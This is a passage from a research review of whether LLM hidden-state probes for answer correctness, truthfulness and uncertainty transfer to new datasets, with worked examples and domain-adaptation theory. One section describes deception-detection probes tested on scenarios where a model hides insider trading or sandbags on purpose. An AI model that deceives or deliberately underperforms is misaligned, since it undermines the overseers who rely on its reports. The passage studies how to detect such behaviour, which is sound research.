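Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe carries over to factual questions but not to mathematical reasoning. However, it works better on simple arithmetic than on Olympic medals, a factual topic, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether the probe transfers. The number of steps needed to reach an answer fits the results better. Naming a city's country or working out a small sum takes about one step, whereas a GSM8K problem takes several, and the researchers describe the medal questions as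 multi-hop. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and there are only five target datasets.

The hidden states do contain some useful information for GSM8K, since a probe trained on GSM8K itself classifies about 66% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe. Training the trivia probe on more questions doesn't help on GSM8K. About 160 trivia questions are enough for a reasonable probe on the other datasets, and 2,560 work as well as the full 48,540, but performance on GSM8K stays near chance at every size.

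For Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of layer explains part of the failure. The researchers chose each model's layer by how well the probe performed on trivia, which for this model meant layer 76 of 80. At layer 32, the trivia probe's AUROC rises from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K and from 0.835 to 0.979 on simple arithmetic. However, finding this layer requires graded answers from the target dataset.

The way the models answered may matter even more. They got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K questions right, while models of similar size get nearly 90% right when they write out their reasoning, so they probably answered with little or no written reasoning. If so, the result shows that a trivia probe can't predict success at multi-step arithmetic under those conditions. Success with written reasoning could be easier or harder to predict.

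Probes trained on narrower datasets than TriviaQA transfer less reliably. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset and found that most of the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so a question's score along one usually does little to predict its score along another. The directions for cities and birth years were exceptions, closer both to each other and to the direction for trivia. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between more pairs of datasets than probes on any other model, but it was the only model of that size in the study.

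Some of the probe's success comes from predicting refusals. Certain models answered "I don't know" to some questions. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, and the probe gave those questions the lowest scores. Predicting refusals is useful to someone who wants to avoid generating pointless answers, but less useful to someone who reads the answers anyway, since a refusal is easy to recognise. Wrong answers with high scores were often close to correct. Mistral 7B, for example, gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882.

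### A good ranking with a useless threshold

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested a classifier whose threshold came from the trivia questions. For Ministral 8B on the city questions, the probe ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but the classifier's accuracy is 0.500. The accuracy is 0.774 with a direction and threshold learned from city questions. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, the AUROC is 0.835 and the accuracy is 0.520, compared with an accuracy of 0.943 after training on arithmetic.

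These accuracies seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight. On GSM8K all six are between 0.500 and 0.503, and the models' success rates there are too low and too varied for ordinary accuracy to be so close to one half. If so, an accuracy of 0.500 means that the classifier puts nearly every question on the same side of the threshold. The scores of all the city questions have moved up or down together, so their order is unchanged.

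Anyone who reuses a correctness probe on a new dataset should therefore expect to set a new threshold. Unlabelled questions from that dataset are enough to set a threshold that withholds a fixed share of the answers, such as the lowest-scoring tenth. Setting one that keeps the error rate below a certain level requires some graded answers.

### Between easy and hard maths

Transfer within mathematics looks much better in *Knowing When to Quit*, where the probe runs while the model writes out its reasoning. At each token, the probe estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, given the prompt and the text so far. The system stops if this estimate falls below the value of giving up. For example, if passing the question to a person is worth 0.4 times as much as a correct answer, the system stops when the estimate falls below 0.4.

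Getting these estimates by sampling would take a great deal of computation. At each point, one would have to generate perhaps 20 continuations and grade them all, so checking 50 points would take 1,000 continuations for one question. The probe needs only one small calculation per token, but giving up partway through an answer doesn't save the tokens already written. When the system gives up on 10% of questions, it saves 63% to 86% as many tokens as a probe that decides before the answer starts.

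The study uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, which solve 88% and 87% of GSM8K but only 43% and 16% of OlympiadBench. It measures selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the answers the system doesn't withhold. When probes trained on OlympiadBench withhold 90% of the answers on that benchmark, selective accuracy is 91% for Qwen and 64% for Phi-3. The best alternatives reach 75% and 34%.

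A probe loses little performance when it moves between GSM8K and OlympiadBench. In both directions, it beats every baseline, including those trained on the target dataset. Every method in the comparison withholds the same share of answers, so the result mainly shows that the probe's ranking of answers transfers. A threshold that withholds a tenth of the answers on GSM8K would probably withhold many more on OlympiadBench, where the models fail much more often.

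### Between programming tasks

In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained correctness probes on programs written by four open models for two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench mostly tests algorithms, while BigCodeBench tests whether a model can use existing software libraries. On LiveCodeBench, probes on a single token's hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.90 in the best settings. Combining several tokens did not consistently help.

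Klassert also tested probes across tasks, programming domains and token positions. He concludes that transfer is feasible, but that the loss in performance depends on the setting and remains a problem for real-world software projects. His conclusion is more cautious than the one for maths, even though the source and target tasks all involve writing code. A model may fail to solve a self-contained puzzle for different reasons than it fails to call the right library function.

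The thesis also reports an F1 score of 0.96 on LiveCodeBench. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged). If 90% of the cases are positive, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.95, so F1 can be high simply because most cases are positive. The AUROC is better evidence that the probe can distinguish correct from incorrect programs.

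### Predicting which option the model will choose

A probe can also predict what a model will answer, whether or not that answer is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose. The models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained the probes on questions from MMLU and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions.

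Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, in contrast to Klassert's results for code. The researchers instead used attention probes, which combine the tokens' hidden states using learned weights. They trained the probes on randomly shortened pieces of reasoning so that they would work at any point in the text.

Boppana and colleagues tested the MMLU probes on 157 GPQA questions, both directly and after fine-tuning on 20 questions. Fine-tuning hardly improved accuracy, which suggests that further training on GPQA would help little, although 20 questions may be too few to have an effect.

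Stronger evidence comes from comparing the probe with forced answering, in which the researchers interrupt the model and make it choose an option immediately. On GPQA, both predict the final choice at near-chance accuracy when the reasoning begins and improve gradually as it continues. The model apparently hasn't settled on an option at the start, so the probe has little to detect, and its low accuracy there doesn't show that it failed to transfer. On MMLU, both predict the final choice well from the start.

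The probe's confidence remains well calibrated on GPQA, so a user can stop the model's reasoning early. For R1 on MMLU, stopping once the probe is 95% confident keeps 97% of the model's accuracy and saves 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also keeps 97% of the accuracy and saves 50% of the tokens, but a user without graded GPQA answers wouldn't know that 80% was a good threshold.

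### Predicting quality scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, used probes to replace a large model that grades answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 score solutions to maths and science problems from 1 to 5 on five aspects: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. They then ran the same solutions through a much smaller model and trained probes on its hidden states to predict the scores. They also trained probes to predict only whether a solution was high quality (4 or 5) or low quality (1 to 3).

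The study tested whether probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH, using Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five aspects, calculated from the study's results.

| Target | Levels | Trained on the target | Transferred | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | two | 83% | 51% | about 50% |
| GSM8K | two | 78% | 40% | about 50% |
| MATH | five | 58% | 18% | about 20% |
| GSM8K | five | 47% | 13% | about 20% |

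Li and colleagues describe the transferred two-level scores as comparable to those on familiar data, but the averages are 32 and 38 percentage points lower. The individual scores range from 24% to 63%, and six of the ten are worse than random guessing.

Guessing gets a higher F1 with two quality levels than with five, so a higher F1 doesn't by itself mean better transfer. The researchers balanced the five scores, so about 60% of the solutions count as low-quality. A probe that labels everything "low" has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75 for that class. Its F1 for the other class is 0, so the weighted average is 0.6 · 0.75 = 45%.

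The transferred probe for informativeness has an F1 of 45.00% on MATH. The fluency probe has an F1 of 23.59%, which is what it would get by labelling all 27 test solutions "high" if 11 of them actually were. Both probes probably put every solution on one side of the threshold, as happened with Ministral's city questions. They might still rank the solutions usefully, but F1 doesn't measure ranking.

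The two-level probes transferred to some extent for consistency and logic. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, they scored 61% for consistency and 63% for logic, with about 100 test solutions each. Some of the other tests are too small to conclude much from, and the one for fluency on GSM8K has only 17 solutions.

### Which patterns hold

The table brings the transfers together. Where a study gives results for several models or aspects, the numbers are averages.

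| Study and model | Probe predicts | Source → target | Familiar data | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, six models | correct answer, before it starts | trivia → cities; birth years; medals | AUROC 0.78 | 0.84; 0.75; 0.66 |
| | | trivia → simple arithmetic | AUROC 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | | trivia → GSM8K | AUROC 0.78 | 0.56 |
| *Knowing When to Quit*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini | correct answer, during reasoning | GSM8K → OlympiadBench | selective accuracy 91% and 64% at 90% abstention | close match |
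| | | OlympiadBench → GSM8K | selective accuracy 99% at 90% abstention | slightly larger gap |
| Klassert, four models | correct program | across coding tasks and domains | AUROC up to 0.90 | feasible, loss varies |
| Boppana and colleagues, R1 and GPT-OSS | option chosen | MMLU → GPQA-Diamond | high accuracy from the start | rises during reasoning, calibration holds |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | quality, two levels | GSM8K → MATH | F1 83% | 51% |
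| | | MATH → GSM8K | F1 78% | 40% |
| | quality, five levels | GSM8K → MATH | F1 58% | 18% |
| | | MATH → GSM8K | F1 47% | 13% |

Probes mostly transfer better between similar tasks than between different ones. Trivia probes work on other short factual questions, and GSM8K probes work on harder maths, but trivia probes fail on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues also found that a GSM8K probe did worse than random guessing on trivia. But there are exceptions. The trivia probe works on simple arithmetic, and the quality probes transfer poorly between two maths datasets. The correctness probes of Kossen and colleagues also lost accuracy between question-answering datasets, more than their entropy probes did.

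Probes seem to transfer slightly better from easy to hard problems than the reverse. The evidence comes mainly from *Knowing When to Quit*, which reports a slight difference for correctness on one pair of datasets and two models. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for quality scores, but their evidence is weak. The five-level probes score 40 points below probes trained on the target when moved from easy to hard problems, and 34 points below when moved from hard to easy, which is the opposite order. All the transferred probes do no better than guessing, so the order means little.

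Only Li and colleagues compare coarse and fine targets. Their two-level probes keep some useful information on a few aspects, while their five-level probes keep almost none. Most of this apparent advantage arises because guessing scores higher with two levels than with five, though it is plausible that a coarse distinction transfers better.

The studies disagree most clearly about maths, and they differ in too many ways to say why. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues train on trivia and read one hidden state before the answer, from models that rarely solve the maths problems. *Knowing When to Quit* trains on maths and reads every token of the reasoning, from models that usually solve GSM8K. Li and colleagues read finished solutions that a different model wrote, and predict another model's judgement of them. The studies also use different metrics (AUROC, selective accuracy and F1), which can't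 be converted into one another. An experiment could separate the effect of the training data from the effect of where the probe reads by applying a trivia-trained probe and a GSM8K-trained probe to the same model's written reasoning on OlympiadBench, both before and during the answer.

None of the five studies includes repeated sampling among its main baselines. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say that sampling methods typically need 10 to 20 answers per query, but they don't test how accurate those answers would be on their datasets. A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions could therefore match sampling with two answers or with twenty, and the break-even number of queries for a transferred correctness probe remains unknown.

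## Why a probe fails on new data

A correctness probe can lose accuracy on a new dataset for several reasons. The new prompts may be harder, or unlike any in training, while the relation between hidden state and label stays the same. The relation may also change, so that hidden states that accompanied correct answers in the source data accompany wrong answers in the target data. Or the probe may still rank the prompts well but give scores that are consistently too high or too low. These problems need different fixes, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

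### One real signal and one cue

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and half of the model's answers are right. The entry h₁ reflects how reliably the model can answer the question, and averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The entry h₂ reflects the subject, with high values for geography and low values for sport. In the source data the model is good at geography and bad at sport, so h₂ averages 2 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones. Among right answers, and among wrong ones, the two entries are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

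The log-odds that an answer is right are then

½[(h₁ + 1)² − (h₁ − 1)² + (h₂ + 2)² − (h₂ − 2)²] = 2h₁ + 4h₂,

so a logistic regression with enough training data learns p = sigmoid(2h₁ + 4h₂). It gives the cue twice the weight of the real signal because the cue separates right from wrong answers more cleanly in the source data. For right answers the total 2h₁ + 4h₂ averages 10, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 16) = 4.47, and the probe is 98.7% accurate.

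On target data where the model is good at sport and bad at geography, right answers have an average h₂ of −2, so their total averages 2 − 8 = −6. The probe correctly classifies only 9.0% of them and, by symmetry, only 9.0% of the wrong answers. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 9.0%, far below guessing. A probe that used only h₁ would have been 84.1% accurate on both datasets.

A complete reversal is the extreme case. If the subject were unrelated to whether an answer is right, with half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones in each subject, the probe's accuracy would be about 54%.

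### Which measure shows which failure

The same probe can also fail in the other ways. The relation could hold, but the target data could contain only doubtful questions, those with a total between −1 and 1. Or every h₂ in the target data could be 4 higher than it would have been in the source data, perhaps because the prompt format is different.

| Target data | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
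|---|---|---|---|
| Like the source data | 98.7% | 0.999 | 0 |
| Only doubtful questions | 62% | 0.66 | 0 |
| Cue reversed | 9% | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 4 added to every h₂ | 54% | 0.999 | 0.45 |

When the new data contains only doubtful questions, AUROC falls but the probe's probabilities remain correct. Retraining would not help, because the probe already gives the best estimate these hidden states allow. Boppana and colleagues found something similar on GPQA, where their probe's accuracy was near chance early in the reasoning but its confidence stayed well calibrated.

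Even if the relation holds, calibration can also fail when the training data covered only part of it. One example is the numerical probe of Piskorz and colleagues, whose list of exponents ends at 4. More varied training data would help in such cases.

When the cue reverses, both measures are bad, and an AUROC well below 0.5 is a particularly clear sign of the reversal. An AUROC of 0.6 is harder to interpret, because the questions may be hard or the probe may be using the wrong direction. Training a second probe on labelled target data helps to distinguish these explanations. If the second probe does much better, the hidden states contain the information and the old probe used the wrong direction.

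Adding a constant to h₂ doesn't change AUROC, so the problem shows up only in accuracy and calibration error. Subtracting 16 from every total would fix this probe completely. The correctness probes that put nearly every city question on one side of the threshold probably had the same kind of problem.

For predicted intervals, coverage is used in place of calibration error. If a probe's forecasts are all half the right size, it ranks the series perfectly, but its intervals may miss most of the values. Low coverage can also mean that the intervals are too narrow. Counting the values above and below the intervals helps distinguish the two problems, because misplaced intervals miss mostly on one side.

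### The domain adaptation bound

Learning theory has a general result on when a classifier trained on one dataset works on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier f in a chosen class, such as all linear probes,

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(f) and ε_T(f) are the probe's error rates on the source and target data. The term d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs are with respect to this class of probes. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of probes in the class, between how often the two probes disagree on source prompts and how often they disagree on target prompts. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single probe in the class can reach.

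To prove the bound, let f* be the probe that reaches λ. The target error of f is at most the target error of f* plus the share of target prompts on which the two disagree. That share exceeds the share of source prompts on which they disagree by at most ½d. On a source prompt, f and f* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

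In the example with the reversed cue, the source error is 0.013. The best single probe for both datasets uses only h₁ and is wrong 15.9% of the time on each, so λ is 0.317. A probe that uses only the sign of h₁ and one that uses only the sign of h₂ disagree on 17.4% of source prompts and 82.6% of target prompts, so ½d is at least 0.65. Adding the three terms gives a bound of at least 0.98. The actual error of 0.91 is within this bound, but a bound so close to 1 is useless in practice.

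The bound also doesn't help in choosing between probes. Its last two terms are the same for every probe in the class, so the probe with the lowest source error always has the lowest bound. In the example, this is the probe that relies on the cue. The probe that uses only h₁ has a higher bound, at least 1.13, even though it works far better on the target data.

Estimating the terms is difficult too. Ben-David and colleagues show that d can be estimated from unlabelled prompts, but they have to add a correction for the limited sample,

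4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of prompts from each dataset, v measures the flexibility of the class (4,097 for linear probes on 4,096 numbers), and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Bringing the correction below 0.1 would take about 260 million prompts from each dataset.

Estimating λ requires target labels, which people who want to reuse a probe usually don't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this type generally contain such a term, which can't be estimated. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this term can matter. In its example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere. Shifting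 both sets of inputs onto the range from 0 to 1 makes them match perfectly, so d is zero. But every input now has opposite labels in the two datasets, so λ is 1, and a rule that makes fewer mistakes on the source data makes more on the target data. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when the hidden states look alike across two datasets.

The bound suggests two possible explanations when a probe fails on new data. If λ is large, no linear probe can work well on both datasets. If λ is small, such a probe exists, but training on the source data failed to find it. Researchers with labels for both datasets can check which explanation applies.

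### Reversed cues in real models

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a reversal almost as complete as the one in the example. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes are nearly perfect on new sentences of this form. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC is close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." These probes probably respond to whether the city and the country belong together, and a match makes a plain sentence true but a negated one false.

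In the middle layers, the probes begin to work on both kinds of sentence. *Truth is Universal* (2024) described two directions in hidden states, one that follows truth in general and one that changes sign with negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the direction that changes sign explains about 38% and the general one 10%. The two are about equal at layer 12, and the general direction explains more in later layers. Accuracy on familiar sentences does not reveal this shift because it is already near its maximum at layer 4.

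A classifier that sees only the wording of a sentence can show whether such a cue is available. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained one on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. It scored 0%, presumably because a big first number makes "larger" true and "smaller" false. Previously published truth probes scored 7% on the same test for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B, so the smaller model's probe behaved much like the wording classifier. After training on both kinds of comparison, the wording classifier was at chance (49%) on Spanish–English translations, while the probes for both models reached 97%, so the probes must have used something more general than wording in that case.

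Changing the labels can have the same effect as reversing a cue. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

A probe can fail on new data even when the cues it learned do not reverse. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect unsupported text on RAGTruth, which includes question answering and summaries, and tested them on HaluEval. Across probes using hidden states from four different models, AUROC on HaluEval was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. AUROC on summaries dropped by 0.10 to 0.17 in the transfer, even though the training data also contained summaries.

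### A few directions that transfer

If a probe fails because it relies on cues, removing the directions that contain them should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their probes detect deceptive answers, not uncertainty, but face the same transfer problem. The source data are 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers from role-playing scenarios in which the model has a chance to lie. The harder target datasets are "Insider Trading Report", in which the model decides whether to admit to using inside information, and "Sandbagging", in which it deliberately does badly on some tasks.

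The researchers computed the principal components of the source hidden states. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. Among the first 100, they looked for a subset on which a probe trained on the source data transfers well. The table shows AUROC.

| Probe | Use of target labels | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, full hidden state | none | 0.706 | 0.606 |
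| Source-trained, components chosen by description | none | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by search | to choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, all 100 components | to fit weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. It stops after about 15 components for Insider Trading Report and 14 for Sandbagging. The weights always come from the source data, and the reported AUROC comes from target examples that the search did not use. The resulting probe does nearly as well as one trained on the target data. This shows that a transferable probe exists, but the search needs target labels to find it.

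Choosing components by description requires no target data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Using these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. On a third, easier dataset, the full probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, so there was little room to improve.

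Two other rules for selecting components failed. Components with the largest weights in the source-trained probe transferred about as badly as the full hidden state, as expected if that probe relied on cues. Components that best separated the classes in the target data did worse than chance on Sandbagging when their weights came from the source data. This is probably because some components separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but with opposite signs, so their source-trained weights push the probe toward the wrong class.

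This is good evidence that a probe can fail even when the hidden states contain a usable signal. But it comes from one model and one small source dataset, and the weak result on Sandbagging suggests that describing components is not yet a reliable way to find the signal.

### Different directions for different datasets

Transfer looks worse for probes of a model's uncertainty about its own answers. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a separate linear probe on each of 16 datasets, covering facts, common sense, school science, maths and programming. They call the probes' weight vectors uncertainty directions, although the probes were trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, and most probes performed close to chance on other datasets. The main exceptions were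 among the maths datasets and among the factual recall datasets, where a probe trained on one dataset sometimes did as well on another as the probe trained on that other dataset.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct types of uncertainty. Their accuracy figures can't fully establish this, because each probe keeps the threshold it learned on its source data, which may not suit the new questions. The probes were also fairly weak on their source data. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy there ranged from 58% to 76% at each probe's best layer, so for some probes it could not fall much further. Reporting AUROC for every pair of datasets would show how much of the failure is due to the threshold.

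The right angles are also weak evidence, because two probes at nearly right angles can give almost the same scores. Suppose hidden states have 100 entries, and the first has a standard deviation of 10 while the others have a standard deviation of 0.1. Two probes both give the first entry a weight of 1 and each of the other 99 a random weight of 1 or −1. The cosine of the angle between the probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 at right angles, is about 0.01 on average. Yet their scores correlate at about 0.99, because almost all the variation comes from the first entry.

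Ying and colleagues therefore use a cosine that takes this variation into account,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target hidden states. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Across pairs of truthfulness datasets, it explains 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising than it seems, since a probe whose scores agree with those of a near-perfect target-trained probe must also do well. Computing it requires that target-trained probe, so it explains transfer afterwards and can't predict it for someone without labels.

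How well correctness probes transfer also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on three datasets and compared them with always guessing the more common label. On a Llama model, the probes beat that guess by 18.9 percentage points on data like their training data and by 15.2 points on the other datasets. On a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse than the guess on average. Claims that language models in general have one uncertainty direction, or many, may therefore be too broad.

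### One shared truth direction, or several local ones

In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B, combining eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. On datasets they weren't trained on, 36% of the probes in middle and late layers recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probes trained on those datasets. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average. This looked like evidence for a fairly general notion of truth.

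But this measure can overstate how well a probe transfers. If the best probe trained on the target data is 95% accurate, a probe that recovers 80% of that accuracy is right 76% of the time. If the best probe is only 62.5% accurate, guessing at random between two options also recovers 80%. Most of the tests also compared alternative answers to the same question, so a badly placed threshold could not lower the score.

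Later studies found that probes transferred more widely in some cases but poorly in others. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets together and tested them on new tasks. One type of linear probe beat both baselines on seven of eight test datasets. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes were close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with the user.

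Poulis and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to check a statement matters more than its subject. A probe trained on single-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so length may have contributed. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt made the directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the old ones, so the same statements in a new template can be new data for a probe.

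These results may mean that the model has a single truth direction, which probes find imperfectly because they mix it with cues from their training data. In support of this, a single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets did well on every one, including those between which separate probes did not transfer. Because one probe can fit them all, λ in the bound is small. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) similarly attributes the near-right angles between its probes to task-specific features, and reports an AUROC of 0.83 for transfer within the part of the hidden states that the tasks share.

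However, a joint probe would also work if every dataset had its own direction. Suppose the label depends only on h₁ in one dataset and only on h₂ in another, and each entry stays near zero in the dataset where it doesn't matter. The probe h₁ + h₂ then works on both, though the datasets share no direction. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. After removing the general directions from the hidden states, they also found directions that predict truth in one domain and are near chance in the others. Adding most of these local directions to the model's activations made it favour correct answers slightly more, while adding the general direction made it favour them slightly less.

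The results of Yoo and Skapars's search are harder to explain if all directions are specific to one dataset. The search's weights came only from role-playing examples but also worked on insider trading, so some directions must represent the same contrast in both datasets. Most plausibly, related datasets share some directions and each also has its own, which ordinary training does not stop a probe from using.

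It is less certain how far this applies to probes that replace sampling. A truth probe classifies a statement already in the prompt as true or false, while a correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be right, which also depends on how good the model is at the subject. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found signals of a model's own errors both in trivia and in a task about pairs of sentences, but the directions were largely specific to the task. Given this finding and the results of Cohen and colleagues, the better working assumption is that correctness probes use local directions, shared mainly within a subject.

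Holding out one dataset at a time would test more directly than training on all of them whether the datasets share one direction. If they do, a probe's accuracy on the held-out dataset should approach that of a probe trained on that dataset as more training datasets are added, whatever their topics. If the directions are local, accuracy should improve only when an added dataset resembles the held-out one. Running the test with both entropy and correctness labels would also show whether entropy probes transfer better because their directions are more widely shared.

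## Training choices that help transfer, and probes used without new labels

Training a probe involves choosing its inputs, how flexible it is, how to label the answers and which datasets to include. Most studies change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a probe transfer. Srey and colleagues varied them separately for correctness probes on seven question datasets, and tested the probes on topics for which they had no labels. When the task changes, a probe with three inputs does better than probes with thousands of inputs. On new topics, the better pre-trained probes are about as accurate as drawing five samples, but so is a score that needs no training.

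### What the probes read

The study compares 19 signals, nearly all of which need only one generated answer. The richest signals are the raw hidden states. One version uses the last layer's state at the answer's last token, and another averages the states over all layers and answer tokens.

A different signal measures attention to the prompt. An attention module contains many parallel units called heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. If a is the average weight on the prompt's tokens and g is the average weight on the answer tokens written so far, the head's lookback ratio is

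a / (a + g).

With a = 0.03 and g = 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. The probe receives one such ratio for every head in every layer. The idea is that a model is more likely to make something up when it stops attending to the question.

The model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. Applying the same conversion at every layer and keeping the ten largest probabilities from each shows at which layer the model settles on a token.

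Two other signals each reduce the whole stack of layers to a single number. The first is the circular variance, which is computed by scaling each layer's average hidden state to length 1, averaging these vectors over the layers, and subtracting the length of the result from 1. It is 0 if all layers point the same way. For two layers that point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the circular variance is 0.29. The second signal the study uses is the logarithm of the covariance determinant. The determinant is small when the layers are close to copies of one another. For two layers with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², or 0.19 when ρ = 0.9.

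A set of features called internal variance consists of these two numbers and the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A linear probe on it has four parameters, compared with 4,097 for a probe on one hidden state of Qwen3-8B.

### A new dataset and a new task

Of the seven datasets, TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA have short-answer questions, ARC and CommonsenseQA have multiple-choice questions, and BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-no questions. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 questions, 80% of them for training. The table shows the average AUROC of linear probes for six of the 19 signals.

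| Signal | Familiar data | Another dataset, same task | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Top token probabilities by layer | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The first column averages over several language models, while the other two appear to come from Qwen3-8B alone, so only large differences between the first column and the others are informative. The lookback ratio does almost as well on another dataset of the same task, but it is close to chance on a different task, probably because the prompts differ. A BoolQ prompt includes a passage and a multiple-choice prompt lists the options, so the same amount of attention to the prompt can mean different things.

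The probe that uses internal variance scores about seven points lower than the one that uses averaged hidden states on familiar data, but more than ten points higher on another task. With only four adjustable numbers, it can learn little about which subjects or phrasings go with right answers in its source data. Yoo and Skapars similarly improved transfer by restricting a deception probe to a few directions.

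When Srey and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 3 12B, raw hidden states and attention again lost much of their lead on other tasks, but the order of the individual signals changed substantially. The best signal in this table may therefore not be the best one for a probe on another language model.

Internal variance also has the lowest calibration error on familiar data, at 0.154, compared with 0.227 for averaged hidden states. Even 0.154 is poor for a test with no change in the data.

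### A single number with the wrong sign

The covariance determinant seems to work better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which makes no sense at face value. A linear probe with one input can learn only a threshold and whether high values go with right or wrong answers. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so if the signal has an AUROC of 0.70 with the correct sign, the only other possible value is 0.30, with the opposite sign.

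For some targets, probes trained on different source datasets produced nearly reversed rankings. An average of 0.529 can therefore come from a mixture of good and bad cases. For example, if every probe scored either 0.70 or 0.30, 57% of them would need the correct sign to produce that average. Srey and colleagues attribute the odd result to unreliable estimates of the sign on the source data, where the estimate from a different source is sometimes correct by luck.

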